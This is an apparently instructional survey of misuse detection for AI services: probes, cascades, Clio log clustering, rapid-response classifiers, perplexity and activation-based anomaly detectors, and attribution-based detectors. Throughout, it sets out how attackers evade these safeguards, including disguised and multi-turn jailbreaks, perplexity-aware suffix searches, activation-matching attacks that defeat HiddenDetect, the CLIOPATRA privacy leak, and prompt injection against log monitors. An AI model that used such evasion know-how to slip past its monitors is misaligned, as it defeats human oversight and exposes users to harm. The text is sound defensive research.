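A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a single harmful request in a long one. If someone puts a 50-token request inside 500,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request's tokens supply only one ten-thousandth of the scores being averaged. In Google's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Google's preferred probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the amount of harmless code matters much less. Training an older design on long inputs also worked, but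 took 22 times as much compute.

The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. They estimate that the probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much to run.

| Test data | Errors by the probe | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless prompts about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
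| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the language model on direct requests but much worse on disguised ones. Checking the output might help with these, because the answer still has to contain something the attacker can use. Kramár and colleagues call probes on outputs an important direction for future work.

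Google's cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to the language model. Anthropic's system instead runs a second check on every exchange with a high probe score. Google's rule saves money on obvious attacks, but it doesn't correct the probe's confident mistakes.

The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The two companies' results cover different subjects and use different measures, so they can't show whose detector is better. But both concluded that a probe should screen all traffic and a language model should examine a small part of it.

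### Finding patterns in the logs

Online detectors look for harms that someone has thought of in advance. Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system for analysing large numbers of stored conversations, partly to find harms that no one anticipated. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as a summary of what the user wanted. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then uses these numbers to group similar conversations into clusters. Finally, a language model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

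Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a stateless detector had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were an automated spam network and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also caught some campaigns that a search for matching text would have missed.

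Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the prices of the time. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could process all of them for about $4,900 daily, or a sample for much less. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because a pattern needs many conversations to form a cluster.

A single request can also be ambiguous in computer use, where a model operates a desktop by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach. A language model reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds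 of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then fit into one prompt. The model uses them to write a report on what the user has been doing, which can make a click farm obvious even if no single interaction reveals it. The report includes a harm rating and references to typical interactions.

If the report suggests abuse, a human reviewer reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a mistaken report would probably cite the interactions that fit its mistake. Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the reports on users, but say they were highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically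 mentioned such attempts.

### From the logs back to the online detector

Logs also let an operator check old traffic for newly discovered attacks. If someone publishes a jailbreak on a forum, the operator can write a signature for it, such as a distinctive phrase or a small classifier, and search stored queries for earlier uses. In a service with 10 million queries a day, a month of logs holds 300 million queries. If the signature wrongly matches 1 benign query in 100,000, the search produces about 3,000 false hits along with the real ones. It helps to know this before using the signature to block live queries, because each false hit would then refuse a customer.

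Offline work can improve the online detector. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers for each cluster of conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The language model's ratings can also be wrong, so disagreements are mainly useful for choosing which conversations staff should look at. Sumers and colleagues use their summaries partly to decide which kinds of misuse need an online classifier.

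The most direct way is to retrain the online detector on attacks that got through. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this takes. They assumed a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, but not in time to stop it. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they took one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the variants and ordinary prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

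Averaged over three protected models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified strategies that the classifier hadn't seen. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the generated variants. Text patterns written by a language model worked well against the original strategies but less well against modified ones, so they may be a good stopgap while the classifier trains.

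Peng and colleagues chose the modifications themselves, and real attackers may be more inventive. They also warn that attackers who learn how a company responds may be able to design attacks that exploit that method.

### What offline detection costs

The most obvious drawback of detecting attacks after the answer is that some harm has already happened. If people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day, and the operator needs three days to notice it and two more to retrain the classifier, users receive about 1,000 harmful answers. This may be acceptable for spam. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may also be adequate when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the operator can fix the classifier before the attacker finishes. It is inadequate when a single answer can cause great damage.

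Storing text is cheap. If each query and answer takes 10 kilobytes, a month of logs at 10 million queries a day needs about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Screenshots and long documents need far more space, but the bigger problem is that customers may not want the operator to keep their data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires keeping data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for at least 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For its most capable models, it also stopped offering zero data retention, under which it keeps no prompts or answers. Many customers objected, especially those in regulated industries.

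Anthropic backed away from the rule in September, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). It now plans to let such customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and to phase this in from autumn 2026. Willing adds that OpenAI announced a system in August for monitoring safety without keeping prompts and outputs. It is too early to say how well either arrangement will detect attacks.

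The retention period and the type of data kept both limit what an operator can find. A 30-day log contains at most one or two requests from an attacker who sends one a month. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy, and the classifier scores for up to seven years. An old score can show that an account has caused concern before, but the operator needs the text to search for a newly discovered jailbreak. The operator first deletes the chats that its systems failed to flag, which are the ones most worth searching again.

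Analysing the logs creates its own privacy risks. For research on ordinary use, Clio prompts its models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the summaries. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the resulting clusters.

The audit didn't test these protections against an attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested them using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats. The attacker knew a victim's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be in the same cluster as the victim's chat and make the cluster's summary reveal the illness. The attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and the model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

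Such an attacker needs to see the summaries. This has become more plausible since August 2026, when Anthropic gave outside researchers access to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from the trial. An independent audit for Anthropic failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that it didn't cover outsiders who plant conversations.

Summaries from safety investigations stay inside the company, so this attack doesn't directly apply to them, but they contain more private information. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, because staff need to trace results to individual accounts. Customers' privacy then depends mainly on restricting which staff may see the results.

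Any language model that monitors logs may read text that attackers wrote, so attackers can try prompt injection on the monitor as well as on the model it protects. For this reason, Sumers and colleagues don't publish the exact prompt for their summariser.

### Choosing a position

An operator can use several positions at once, and a large service probably should. The table gives a starting point for the most common situations.

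| Situation | Where to run the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One answer could do serious harm | On the input and on the streaming output, with the prompt in view | Later action comes after the harm |
| The answer is short, such as a label or a score | Before the service releases the answer | Waiting costs little, and the detector can read everything |
| Harm builds up over many answers, and customers are sensitive to delay | In parallel, with action on the next request | A slower detector can be more accurate, and one extra answer matters little |
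| An AI agent can take actions that are hard to undo | Before each such action | The operator can't reverse the action afterwards |
| Each request looks innocent, but many accounts follow the same pattern | In batches over logs, with clustering | The evidence lies in the similarity between accounts |
| The product is new and nobody knows how people will misuse it | In batches over logs, with summaries and human review | Nobody can yet train a classifier for the misuse |
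| Someone has just discovered a new jailbreak | In batches over old logs, then on the input after retraining | The logs show past use and likely false alarms |
| The customer doesn't allow the operator to keep data | Online, or over logs that the customer stores | The operator has no logs of its own to search |

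## Flagging single inputs that look unusual

A stateless anomaly detector assumes that attack inputs fall in regions where normal inputs are rare, and in principle it needs no examples of attacks. A natural score for an input x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, so rarer inputs score higher.

Estimating p(x) directly is infeasible for most inputs. Even a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail contains 3,072 colour values, and no service receives enough pictures to learn how common each combination is. Detectors therefore use substitutes that are easier to compute. The detection and false-positive rates below are per input.

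### Distance from normal features

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and chooses a label from them. Pictures of dogs usually have similar features, so a picture that the classifier labels "dog" but whose features are far from those of other dogs is suspicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. (They are a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied soft labels.)

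The detector first runs the training images through the classifier and records their features f(x). It computes the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

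If the features in each class are Gaussian, this score rises as the probability density under the nearest class falls, so it is a workable substitute for −log p(x).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance account for correlations between features. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image that is 1 above the mean on both has a squared distance of about 1. An image that is 1 above on one feature and 1 below on the other has a squared distance of 20, because that combination is rare even though each value is common on its own. Ordinary distance would treat the two images alike.

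Lee and colleagues improved the score in two ways. Before measuring the distance, they nudge the image towards the nearest class, which separates normal and abnormal images more clearly. They also compute the score at several layers of the network and take a weighted sum. They learn the weights from normal images and adversarial examples, so the full detector needs some attacks to train on.

They tested it on four standard methods of making adversarial examples. With a common type of network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the AUC was above 0.99 for the two simplest methods, 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a very small change. When they learned the weights only from the simplest attack, the AUC fell to 0.78 for DeepFool but was still 0.94 for Carlini and Wagner's method. The paper's introduction gives the 96% figure as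 a detection rate at 5% false positives, while its results section gives it as an AUC. It is probably an AUC, and the difference matters to anyone setting a threshold.

### Comparing an image with a coarser copy

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers hide their changes in the extra detail. Their detector runs the classifier on both the original image and a coarser copy, made for example by cutting the number of levels per colour from 256 to 32, or by replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. A normal image should get nearly the same probabilities both times, but the coarser copy of an adversarial example may lose the change that fooled the classifier, so the probabilities may differ.

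If g_i(x) is the probability of label i for image x, and x_sq is the coarser, "squeezed" copy, the score is

s(x) = Σ_i |g_i(x) − g_i(x_sq)|.

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an altered photograph of a dog a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and gives the squeezed copy 0.20 and 0.80. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The detector uses several kinds of squeezing and keeps the highest score, since each kind removes different changes. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only legitimate images, with a target of at most 5% false positives.

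| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The ImageNet detector, calibrated on only about 450 legitimate images, missed its false-positive target on new ones. Detection rates also varied widely around the averages. The CIFAR-10 detector caught all the successful attacks of one advanced type but only 21% of those made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the older attack made larger changes, which survived the squeezing.

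If so, an attacker could evade the detector by changing the image a little more. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) confirmed that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion to the images.

Xu and colleagues had tested an adaptive attacker themselves, but only on images of digits. When the attacker could change pixels by any amount, 68% of attempts to cause any misclassification succeeded, compared with about 1% when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was reasonable for digits but a poor guide to photographs, where much smaller changes can fool a classifier.

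### The perplexity of a prompt

Text has an advantage over images here, because a language model already estimates how likely each token is given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these estimates. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the usual definition for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log Pr(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

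In 2023, researchers published an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a forbidden request so that the model answers it. The string is usually gibberish, so it should have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas proposed a filter for such suffixes the same year. According to *SafeAligner* (2024), the filter approves or denies a request based on the input's perplexity.

A long prompt can hide the gibberish, though. Suppose a clean prompt has 180 tokens with a mean log-probability of −3, so its perplexity is e³ ≈ 20. An attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a mean of −9. The mean for the whole prompt is now

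(180 × (−3) + 20 × (−9)) / 200 = −3.6,

and the perplexity is e^3.6 ≈ 37. Honest prompts easily differ by that much. But if the detector scores each run of ten tokens separately, a run inside the suffix has a perplexity of e⁹ ≈ 8,100, about 400 times that of the clean text.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions of the filter on five open language models. They set each threshold at the highest value in a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so that the filters would react to suffixes and not to the requests. At most 1% of the prompts with a suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one.

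The whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a high of 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues call dropping about one in ten benign queries untenable. With the windowed filter, a service that receives 10 million benign queries a day would flag 890,000 of them.

Jain and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker whose search penalised high perplexity. These attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter, and a heavier penalty made the attack useless. Shorter suffixes passed somewhat more often, at 32%. Jain and colleagues think the attacker struggles because a program can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace one token with another, which makes it hard to satisfy two goals at once.

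### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew them

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the anomaly assumption for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They examined ten detectors from seven papers, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew the detector's parameters, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy on different data.

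They attacked each detector by searching for an image that both fooled the classifier and got a low score from the detector. The table covers seven of the ten detectors.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained to recognise adversarial images (two detectors) | About 98% detected on digits; on photographs, 70% at 40% false positives | Every attack on digits succeeded, with 10–13% more distortion |
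| A network that reads the classifier's inner layers | 81% detected on photographs, at 28% false positives | Evaded, with no visible change |
| Unusual patterns of variation among pixels | Worked on digits, but found no difference on photographs | Evaded on digits |
| Density of normal images near the input's features | Worked on digits but not on photographs | Evaded on digits, with changes starting to be visible |
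| Disagreement between randomised versions of the classifier | 75% detected on digits, 95% on photographs | 98% of attacks succeeded |
| Blurring the image before classification | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks on digits | Evaded with no extra distortion |

The other three failed too. One of them compared whole sets of images, and couldn't tell 10,000 adversarial photographs from 10,000 normal ones.

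The density result is the most direct evidence against the assumption. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples lay in a denser region than the original photographs, so by this measure they usually looked more normal than the originals.

The detector that used patterns among pixels did find a real anomaly on MNIST, but only because the attacks had put faint grey values in the black frame around each digit. An attacker can avoid this detector by leaving the frame unchanged, and photographs have no such frame. An operator who finds a large difference between attacks and normal inputs should therefore identify its cause before relying on it.

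Carlini and Wagner judged only the randomised classifier "not completely broken". It switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the label stays the same. Their first attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of attempts, and they succeeded only after redesigning the search. On photographs, the attack needed about five times as much distortion as before, though people still couldn't see it.

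Keeping the other detectors secret gave them little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of a detector on half the data and a second copy on the other half. Up to 98% of the images they made to evade the first copy also evaded the second.

### Did better measurements help?

One response was to look for subtler signs of abnormality, such as high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID describes how normal inputs fill the space around a given input. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours if they lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane, so the growth rate gives an estimate of the local dimension. In 2018, Ma and colleagues found that LID was much higher around the adversarial examples they tested than around normal images.

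*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested whether LID could work as a detector, although LID's inventors had presented it only as a way to study adversarial examples. The obvious adaptive attack, which penalised a high LID, failed. But Athalye and colleagues produced other adversarial examples that the detector classified as benign 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unmodified images. A defender who tried only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust.

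*GradID* (2025) revives the idea with a different measurement. It estimates the dimension of the gradients of the classifier's error with respect to its parameters, on the hypothesis that adversarial examples have a *lower* dimension than normal images. This may well separate existing attacks from normal images, but LID did too, so that result wouldn't show that GradID can detect attacks designed to evade it.

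In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why many adaptive tests had been too weak. Earlier attackers usually combined two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, in one weighted sum, so the search could use up the permitted change to the input on one goal and fail at the other. The new attack works only on the goal it has not yet met, and changes the input in directions that disturb the other as little as possible.

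Bryniarski and colleagues used it on four published detectors that nobody had broken. One plants weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks leave a recognisable pattern. Another is a network trained on the classifier's activations, a third compares the answers of two classifiers, and the last uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted and the detector raised no flag. The table shows the results for attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range.

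| Detector | Success in earlier tests | New attack, at 5% false positives | New attack, at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Activation classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Two classifiers compared | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | 99% | 54% |

With a limit of about 3%, a common choice in research, every attack succeeded at a 5% false positive rate. The last column shows that an operator could reject half of all honest images and still miss many attacks. The result for pixel statistics is a little less certain, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final stage, whereas they used the inventors' own code or models for the other three.

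These attackers had full access to the detector, which a customer of a remote service would not have. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss, and theoretical work by Florian Tramèr implies that a strong detector is as hard to build as a robust classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector against attacks like those of Bryniarski and colleagues. The defence then depends on how strong an attack the developer can run.

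### Fluent attacks and unusual customers

Language poses a more basic problem, because an attacker may have nothing abnormal to hide. A jailbreak can be a clear, grammatical story that asks the model to play a character, with every word predictable from the ones before it. The harm is in what the text asks for, which perplexity doesn't measure.

By Bayes' rule, the evidence that an input x is an attack depends on the ratio p_attack(x) / p(x), where p_attack(x) is how common x is among attacks and p(x) is how common it is in ordinary traffic. An anomaly detector estimates only p(x). Suppose a certain kind of role-play makes up 1 in 100 attack prompts and 1 in 10,000 benign ones, while mathematics written in a particular minority language makes up 1 in 1,000,000 of both. The ratio is 100 for the role-play and 1 for the mathematics, so the role-play is far stronger evidence of an attack. But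 the anomaly detector gives the mathematics a higher score because it is rarer in ordinary traffic.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms.

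Even a typing error can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the typing error. One odd token dominates the average because the sentence is so short, and the same can happen in a short window of a long prompt. Such a filter would probably often flag text from people who write in a second language or use a lot of jargon.

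Attack text can also be more unusual than average but still within the normal range. *Someone Hid It* (2026) studied attackers who alter a document to change how a search system for language models ranks it. The changes raised the perplexity of every altered document. But in collections of about 50,000 documents, none of the altered documents exceeded the highest natural perplexity, and most would not have been among the 100 with the highest perplexity. An operator who deleted those 100, or 0.2% of the collection, would lose 100 unaltered documents and probably miss the attack.

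### Reading a language model's activations

Fluent jailbreaks that look normal as text may still produce unusual activations inside the model. An anomaly detector compares a prompt's activations with those of ordinary prompts, whereas the probes that Google and Anthropic use learn from labelled attacks.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) returns to the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose. Its measurements from different layers vary by different amounts and are strongly correlated, which Σ⁻¹ handles well. The paper uses a standard correction to keep the estimate of Σ stable.

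Its definition of normal is also sensible, because the reference prompts include plainly worded harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The detector therefore flags disguised requests and relies on the model's own training to refuse plain harmful ones. Adversarial prompts from a new attack in the paper were well separated from the reference prompts, and the detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the detector works when an attacker tries to keep a prompt close to the reference prompts.

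Some jailbreaks may not be far from normal. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) concludes that jailbreaks make "subtle, structured changes" to a model's activations while leaving its processing otherwise normal. The Mahalanobis distance can detect a small change in a direction where ordinary prompts hardly vary, but if they vary a lot in that direction, the change can't be distinguished from normal variation.

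*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports the clearest adaptive test. It used 500 benign prompts and 500 jailbreaks to test four detectors that read a model's internal signals, each against an attack designed for that detector. One of the four, HiddenDetect, compares activations at certain layers with a reference direction and flags a prompt when the similarity is high. It is closer to a test for known warning signs than to a pure anomaly detector, but an attacker can suppress either kind of signal.

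The attack on HiddenDetect searched for jailbreaks that kept this similarity low, and the detection rate fell to nearly zero. On Llama 2, 78% of the attacks both got a harmful answer and escaped detection, as did 90% on Vicuna, another open model. The paper reporting the attack also proposes a competing detector, so an independent replication would be useful, and both models date from 2023. Still, the history of image detectors would lead us to expect this result.

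It also weakens the hope that adaptive attacks are too hard to carry out on text. Jain and colleagues stressed that their finding depended on the search methods available in 2023. The later attack used a search method from the same family and satisfied two goals at once. Making activations look normal may be easier than keeping text readable, so this result doesn't show that the windowed perplexity filter would also fail.

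### What a detector of careless attackers is worth

Defenders of these methods can reply that many attackers don't study the detector, and that those who do must work harder. There is decent evidence for the first claim. The windowed perplexity filter stopped every standard suffix attack in Jain and colleagues' test, and the randomised classifier caught 95% of attacks on photographs when the attacker didn't know about it.

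However, Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than the inventors had claimed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. The detector that read inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks but 81% of strong ones. A careless attacker who downloads a recent tool may therefore do better than a careful one with an old tool. Real attackers can also use crude methods that these detectors weren't built to catch, like the phishers who cropped and blurred their images.

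The evidence on how much extra time attackers need to evade a detector varies by type of input. For images, the extra time is small. The adaptive attack on feature squeezing took 20 seconds per digit, about 60 times as long as the ordinary attack. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on one graphics processor for small photographs and a few hours for larger ones. These times might discourage someone who wants to alter a million images, but probably not someone who needs only one.

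Jain and colleagues estimate that suffix attacks on text models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. The standard suffix attack in their tests used 513,000 model evaluations. A filter that forces the attacker to repeat the search with a harder goal could therefore be worth having. But it adds work only for attackers who run automated searches for strange strings, not for someone who writes a fluent jailbreak by hand or copies one. The 2024 survey notes that low-perplexity attacks attracted more interest because so many defences filter on perplexity.

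Such a detector is probably best used as Jain and colleagues suggest, to send high-perplexity prompts to other defences or to provide evidence in a wider search for malicious users, instead of to refuse prompts. As the Gemini report points out, the score takes almost no extra computation if the service uses the token probabilities that the model already computes. Flagging 9% of traffic is tolerable in that role, since the first stage of Anthropic's first cascade passed about 10% on to the next stage. But the operator should run the perplexity filter alongside another first-stage detector, because on its own it would let most fluent jailbreaks through.

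## Using explanations of the model's decision to flag attacks

An attack that an anomaly detector misses may still show up in the attributions for the model's decision. Explanation-based detectors rely on the hypothesis that an attacked input gets its label for different reasons than a normal input does, so its attributions differ.

There is a decent argument that explanations of a model's decision can reveal an attack. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) uses an earlier distinction between robust and non-robust features. In a photograph of a car, the robust features include the wheels and windows. An attacker who can change the photograph only slightly can't remove them. Non-robust features are faint patterns that help a classifier predict the label but that a tiny change can alter. If an attack alters only these patterns, they must be responsible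 for the wrong label, and the attributions should show it.

### Attributions in a model with three features

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows a speed limit sign from three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. R is a round outline, D is digits, and T is a faint texture that people don't notice but that was common on speed limit signs in the training data. The classifier computes

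f = 0.3·R + 0.6·max(D, T).

A normal speed limit sign has all three features, so f = 0.9. The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output falls when we mask one feature by setting it to 0. Masking the outline lowers f by 0.3. Masking only the digits or only the texture changes nothing, because the other one keeps the second term at 0.6. The scores for the outline, digits and texture are therefore 0.3, 0 and 0, which leaves most of the output unexplained.

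Shapley values solve this problem. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a coalition. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are visible. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The formula averages the increase from adding feature i over all the orders in which we could reveal the features. For the digits on a normal sign, the calculation is:

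| Features already visible | Output before adding digits | Output after | Increase | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Outline | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| Texture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Outline and texture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The texture also gets 0.3 by symmetry, and the outline gets 0.3 because it always adds that amount. The three values add up to 0.9, the difference between the output with every feature visible and the output with none.

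Now suppose an attacker adds the faint texture to a stop sign, which has neither a round outline nor digits. The output is 0.6, so the classifier labels the image a speed limit sign. Both methods attribute 0 to the outline, 0 to the digits and 0.6 to the texture. A detector can distinguish this sign from a genuine speed limit sign by comparing these attributions with the normal pattern. But it can't flag every image in which the texture contributes to the output, because the texture has a Shapley value of 0.3 on the genuine sign too.

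### Three detectors for images

Fidel and colleagues used SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values for large models. Instead of pixels, they computed attributions for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which represent high-level features. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 attributions. They then trained a neural network to distinguish the signatures of about 19,000 normal images from those of about 10,000 adversarial ones.

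Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on the MNIST digits, against a wide range of white-box and black-box attacks. It did about as well when they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on that type. This is encouraging, but an AUC of 0.966 means that a randomly chosen normal image still gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen attack 3.4% of the time.

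No attacker in the study tried to evade the detector. Fidel and colleagues leave this to future work and say it would not be trivial, because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. This is probably weak protection. A single linear layer connects the 64 neurons to the class scores, so a neuron's Shapley value for each score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average. Before the classifier converts the scores to probabilities, the 640 attributions therefore contain no more information than the 64 activations. An attacker could target the activations directly, as Bryniarski and colleagues did when they evaded a detector that uses activations.

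Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, worked with individual pixels. They used integrated gradients, which start from a baseline image b and move to the actual image x in m small steps. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = ((x_i − b_i) / m) · Σ_h ∂f/∂x_i (b + (h/m)(x − b)), for h = 1 to m.

The method averages the gradient for that pixel along the path, then multiplies the average by how much the pixel's value has changed. In one example, the classifier was 99.00% confident that a photograph showed an African elephant and 99.21% confident that the attacked version showed a ping-pong ball. Confidence alone wouldn't reveal the attack, but the attributions for the two images looked different.

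They used 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs and held out 20% for testing. The attacks were three versions of the basic iterative method, which repeatedly moves pixels a small step along the gradient. One version aimed for any wrong label, one for a random label and one for the second most likely label. Logistic regression on the attributions classified about 99% of the test images correctly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 99.8% to 99.9% right.

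These figures are impressive, but half the test images were attacks. Even if none of the 2,000 clean images had raised a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.15%, which is far too high for a service where attacks are rare. Saito and Wang also tested only one family of attacks, none of which was designed to make the attributions look normal.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures the spread of an image's leave-one-out scores using the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. This range was usually larger for attacked images. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks move images into an unstable region near the boundary between two labels, where masking a single pixel can noticeably change the output.

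Saito and Wang found almost the reverse, with smaller attributions on attacked images than on clean ones. Both findings could be right, since the attribution methods, classifiers and attacks were different. But they suggest that attacks may not all make explanations abnormal in the same way. For example, an attack that makes the classifier very confident may put the image far from the decision boundary, where masking one pixel has little effect.

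Yang and colleagues had this problem too, because the spread at the output did poorly on attacks with varied confidence. So they also measured the spread for neurons in the middle layers and used logistic regression to combine the measurements. The table shows results for this full version on CIFAR-10. For the last three rows, they trained the detector on attacks with mixed confidence.

| Attack | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 5% |
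|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, a strong iterative attack | 0.999 | 96% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
| An attack that changes few pixels | 0.981 | 46% | 82% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 94% |
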